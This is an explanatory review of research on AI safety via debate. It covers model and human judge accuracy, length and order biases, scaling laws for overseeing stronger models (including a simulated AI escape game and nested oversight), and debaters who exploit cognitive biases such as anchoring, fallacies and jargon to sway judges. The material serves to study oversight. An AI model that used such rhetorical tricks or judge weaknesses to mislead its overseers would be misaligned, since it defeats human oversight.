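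In the top row, the debaters are about 320 Elo points apart with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and about 150 apart with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Across all 40 pairings, win rates differed from 50% by an average of 9.4 percentage points with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 7.5 with Claude 2.1 and 5.1 with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

A judge that often guesses would produce this pattern. Suppose a good judge picks the truthful side 76% of the time, and a weaker one reaches the same verdict in half the debates and guesses at random in the rest. The weaker judge is right 63% of the time, so the correct-answer advantage falls from 200 points to about 90. The gaps between the debaters' overall ratings shrink in roughly the same proportion. A graph of advantage against rating could then slope upwards just as steeply for the weak judge, even though better debaters improved its accuracy much less. Comparing judges by their accuracy on the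 same debates is therefore safer than comparing these slopes.

GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges with every debater, although all three were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. With the best-of-16 debaters, debate closed more of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it when the judge was more capable. In consultancy, more capable judges closed less of that gap.

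GPT-4-Turbo probably led partly because it had also selected the debaters' arguments. The three judges hardly differed in the bottom row of the table, the only pairing without such selection. The debaters' rankings also fit this explanation. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 ranked fourth with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, seventh with Claude 2.1 and eighth with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Khan and colleagues attributed this to the mismatch between the model selecting the arguments and the model judging them, and saw no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built on their own model.

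### How a bias that favours neither side can hurt the truthful side

Model judges also respond to features unrelated to the answer, such as an argument's length. To measure this effect, Khan and colleagues told versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write about 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. The wordier versions earned higher ratings. The effect made it hard to tell whether critique-and-refinement improved arguments or just lengthened them, so in the main experiments the researchers only accepted arguments of 70 to 150 words.

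The order of the answers also affected verdicts, most of all GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-4-Turbo was about as consistent as people were when they had a debate to read. It was usually less confident in verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped, but it was still more than 98% confident in about a quarter of them.

A preference for the first answer helps the truthful side as often as it helps the false side, so it might seem harmless on average. It isn't. Let *A* be the truthful side's advantage without the bias, and let the bias be worth *B* points to whichever side happens to benefit. If each side benefits half the time,

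$$\text{judge accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1+10^{-(A+B)/400}}+\frac{1}{1+10^{-(A-B)/400}}\right]$$

With *A* at 200 and no bias, the judge is right 76% of the time. With a bias of 200 points, the truthful side wins 91% of the debates in which the bias helps it and 50% of the others, so accuracy falls to 70% and the measured advantage to about 150 points. With a bias of 400 points, accuracy falls to 60% and the measured advantage to about 75 points. The truthful side loses more from the bias than it gains because it was already winning most debates. Having the judge read every transcript in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did, stops the bias from favouring a particular debater, but it doesn't recover the lost accuracy.

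Longer debates can also be harder for a weak judge. Khan and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline in accuracy after the second round to its poor ability to weigh arguments. They infer that the false side becomes more persuasive to model judges as a debate goes on, and suggest the truthful side could prevent this by finding better quotes. Letting the judge question the debaters between rounds didn't help either. When GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions, every model judge that read the debate was less accurate than with an ordinary debate. Asking questions made no difference to human judges' accuracy.

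In consultancy, by contrast, more rounds improved accuracy. Correct and incorrect consultants both became less convincing as the questioning went on, perhaps because the judge deferred to them less. If a judge starts out believing almost everything, becoming slightly more skeptical can make it much more accurate, and a debate already makes the judge more skeptical in the first round.

### When debaters outgrow the judge

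Debate is meant for judges that are weaker than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as this difference grows, in debate and in three other contests between an overseer and an adversary: a party game about finding a hidden killer, a search for sabotaged code, and a simulated escape by an AI system. They measured a model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

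The debate experiment used 13 models and paired every judge with every debater. Each pairing covered 20 questions from each of four datasets that Kenton and colleagues had also used. The two debaters took turns for three rounds, and the judge could not see any source text. The judge won if it picked the correct answer, and the debaters won otherwise. These results gave every model one rating as a judge and another as a debater.

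Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to general ability *g*. They assume that a model needs some minimum ability $g_1$ before it can play at all, and that beyond some higher ability $g_2$ it can't play any better. Between the two, its rating in the game rises in a straight line:

$$E(g)=E_1+\alpha\,(g-g_1)$$

The slope α is the number of points in the game that a model gains for each point of general ability. A tournament of a simple counting game showed all three stages, as weak models failed, better ones improved and the best ones found the perfect strategy.

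In debate, judges' ratings rose with general ability on TruthfulQA, QuALITY and PrOntoQA, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. On BoolQ, both were mostly flat. In an online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers call the results very promising because smarter judges are better at finding the right answer, while smarter debaters are no better at stopping them.

Each result pairs one judge with one debater model, so the two debaters were presumably copies of the same model, and one of the two won each debate. The model's rating could rise only if the judge was wrong more often, so these ratings don't measure persuasiveness. A flat line therefore means that a given judge was about equally accurate whether the debaters were weak or strong.

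This tests the effect of debater strength directly, with the judge held fixed, and the result doesn't match the earlier one on QuALITY. Stronger debaters should have had lower ratings if the truthful side's advantage grew with skill, because judges would have seen through them more often, and higher ratings if it shrank. Neither clearly happened. With only 20 questions per dataset, the test is too small to overturn the larger experiment, and a high rating on Chatbot Arena may not make a model good at debating. But the result is some evidence that the advantage can stay constant across quite different models.

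Engels and colleagues also estimate how often oversight would succeed if the adversary were 400 Chatbot Arena points above the overseer. They estimate 51.7% for debate and 9.4% to 13.5% for the other three contests. Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who tosses a coin succeeds half the time. A 51.7% success rate corresponds to an advantage of only 12 Elo points for the correct answer. As the gap grows further, the estimate for debate falls towards 50%.

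Nobody measured this success rate. The 14 models in the whole project span only 274 points of general ability, so a gap of 400 lies outside the data. The estimate also assumes that a trusted weak model can oversee a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. With *n* such steps, all of which must succeed, the chance of success is

$$p=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+10^{(H_j-G_j)/400}}$$

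where $G_j$ is the overseer's rating in step *j* and $H_j$ the adversary's. Engels and colleagues choose the number of steps that makes *p* as large as possible. More steps mean smaller gaps but more chances to fail. Three steps that each succeeded 80% of the time, for example, would give 51% overall.

A gap of 400 points can arise because the debaters improved or because the judge is weak, so the fall towards 50% is not evidence that stronger debaters fool judges more often. If the debaters' line is flat, the judge's accuracy in a single debate depends only on its own ability, not on the debaters' strength. Some gap may be necessary, since Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when critics were better than the judge at spotting errors.

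### Judges who already have an opinion

People who judge a debate about an obscure science-fiction story have no stake in the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. One was that home-made cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Each judge answered once, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again.

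Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges equally, by about seven percentage points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15 points, against 5 for sceptical judges), but this is because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical ones more accurate.

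Consultants did the most harm when they argued for a wrong answer before a judge who had started with the right one. About half of these judges gave up the right answer. Debate gave judges some protection. Judges with mainstream views switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies.

An accuracy of 70.1% corresponds to an advantage of about 150 Elo points. About 95 of those points reflect how often judges were already right before the debates, so the arguments added only about 55. Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence in their first answer and 33% of those who were very confident.

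Rahman and colleagues found that telling debaters what the judge believed barely changed the judge's accuracy. They had GPT-4o judge while playing people from the study, with their ages, politics and views on COVID-19. Accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters knew this profile and 77.3% when they didn't. Both sides could tailor their arguments, so the information gave neither much of an advantage. With no profile to play, GPT-4o scored 69.8% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7%, so a weaker model isn't always a worse judge.

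Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments used ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). They wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each subject, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a correct general belief about the subject. Unlike the judges in the COVID-19 experiment, each person read only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't influence the verdict. In all, 507 people took part in five experiments.

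| Experiment | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate raised accuracy by a statistically significant 16 percentage points in the second experiment, but judging by the percentages, the group had only 92 judges. Of these, 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards, so the true final accuracy could plausibly be between 47% and 68%. The evidence that debate corrected mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence that these judges ended up more accurate than a coin toss. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions that had not been debated, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not significant.

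Model judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Both models knew most of the answers before the debate, whereas the people were wrong more often than right. Because debate had much more room to help the people and more chances to mislead the models, the comparison doesn't show that people are better judges of debates.

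### Rhetoric that works for whoever uses it

The experiments on prior opinions didn't vary how the debaters argued. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style alone could affect a verdict. The debates used four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side made three speeches: an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. Neither side could make up evidence.

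The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They used four such methods:

- anchoring, which relies on people's tendency to stick with the first information they receive
- logical fallacies, such as offering a false choice between two explanations
- jargon that sounds expert but adds nothing
- extra length

The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches in each manipulated debate, sometimes the truthful side's and sometimes the false side's. This produced 64 manipulated debates, and four unmanipulated ones served as a baseline.

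Liu and colleagues had 369 participants after excluding people who had read too fast or failed a check on the story. Each participant judged one debate and received a bonus for naming the culprit. Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four methods of manipulation ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was significant alone, since fewer people had seen each one, and the experiment couldn't show that any method worked better than the others.

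The size of the effect depends on how the researchers chose the debates. They showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the manipulated side and none changed it the other way. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Jargon or padding that hadn't been selected this way would probably have less effect on people. But best-of-N and training against a model judge select arguments in much the same way, so the result may be a fair guide to how a debater optimised against one could affect a person.

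Participants were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, although it looks like a bigger problem than style. The order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and the evidence may have been clearer in the first pair. The two figures imply an overall accuracy of around 52%, so the truthful side had hardly any advantage to lose in these debates.

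Spotting the manipulation may have helped people resist it. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, they were asked about manipulation after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have already rejected. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, while those who gave other kinds of reasons were right 46%.

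### Could rhetoric shrink the advantage as debaters improve?

When both sides are about equally likely to win, a shift of 8.6 percentage points equals about 60 Elo points. The table shows how a trick of that size would affect a truthful side that otherwise has a 200-point advantage.

| Who uses the trick | Judge accuracy | Correct-answer advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side, or both equally | 76% | 200 |
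| One side, at random | 75% | 195 |
| Only the false side | 69% | 140 |
| Only the truthful side | 82% | 260 |

If both sides use the trick equally well, its effects cancel out, and if chance decides who uses it, accuracy barely changes. The truthful side's advantage shrinks noticeably only if the false side uses the trick more often or gains more from it. That is plausible, because a debater with good evidence needs rhetoric less. The main analysis by Liu and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because it combines debates in which the truthful side used the trick with those in which the false side did.

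Stronger tricks can also do more damage. A 60-point trick used at random barely reduces the truthful side's advantage, but by the earlier formula, a 400-point trick would reduce an advantage of 200 points to about 75. If more skilled debaters found much stronger tricks that worked unpredictably, the truthful side's advantage could fall even if true answers remained as easy to defend as before. Models trained against weak judges have sometimes found tricks of that strength.

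The advantage could shrink in this way, but the experiments with people don't show that it does. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o in every debate and Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, so neither study shows how a weaker or stronger debater would have changed the results. Liu and colleagues varied the style of the arguments but not the ability of the model that wrote them. They told the model which tricks to use and did not test whether a model would discover them by trying to win.

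Only Khan and colleagues have tested human judges on debaters of different strengths. Their judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger, which is the opposite of what we would expect if stronger debaters misled people more. However, the questions differed, and the strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, is weak by late 2026 standards. A proper test would have several generations of models argue the same questions before human judges, with each model debating a copy of itself, and check whether the judges' accuracy stops rising or starts to fall.

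### Would a panel of judges help?

A debater can exploit a judge's errors more easily if it can predict them. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show theoretically that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that a diverse jury might reduce this risk.

The jury has to be diverse, as a short calculation shows. If each judge has a 60% chance of being right and they err independently, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. But if the false side has found an argument with a 60% chance of misleading each judge, the majority of three is *wrong* 65% of the time and the majority of seven 71%. Adding judges of the same kind then makes a wrong verdict more likely, while adding judges whom the argument doesn't mislead can reverse the majority.

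On QuALITY, where judges were usually right, voting worked as this calculation suggests. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate three times with some randomness and took the majority verdict, which raised accuracy by four percentage points. More votes didn't raise it further. In consultancy, voting made the judge very slightly worse. Combining the verdicts of up to six human judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each had read a separately generated debate on the question, so part of this gain may come from averaging out the debaters' mistakes rather than the judges'.

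Carro and colleagues tested panels of human judges and panels of model judges. The human panels did best with weighted voting, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With panels of three to seven models, no method of voting or discussion significantly improved accuracy, and larger panels did no better.

Discussion among similar models could favour the wrong answer. Panel members in a correct minority often gave in to the majority, while those in an incorrect minority switched to the right answer less often, even though the correct minorities had started out more confident. In panels of different models, the pattern was reversed. This fits the theoretical case for diversity, but the evidence comes from discussions after a debate, and the debaters were not trying to exploit any weakness that the judges shared.

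Another option is to improve the judge. Khan and colleagues put four example debates with their correct verdicts in GPT-4-Turbo's prompt, and its accuracy rose by about six percentage points. The same examples did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo, but after training on 569 examples based on human debates, it judged about as well as Claude 2.1. It improved only when the researchers trained it on the correct answers alone, and got worse when they also trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.
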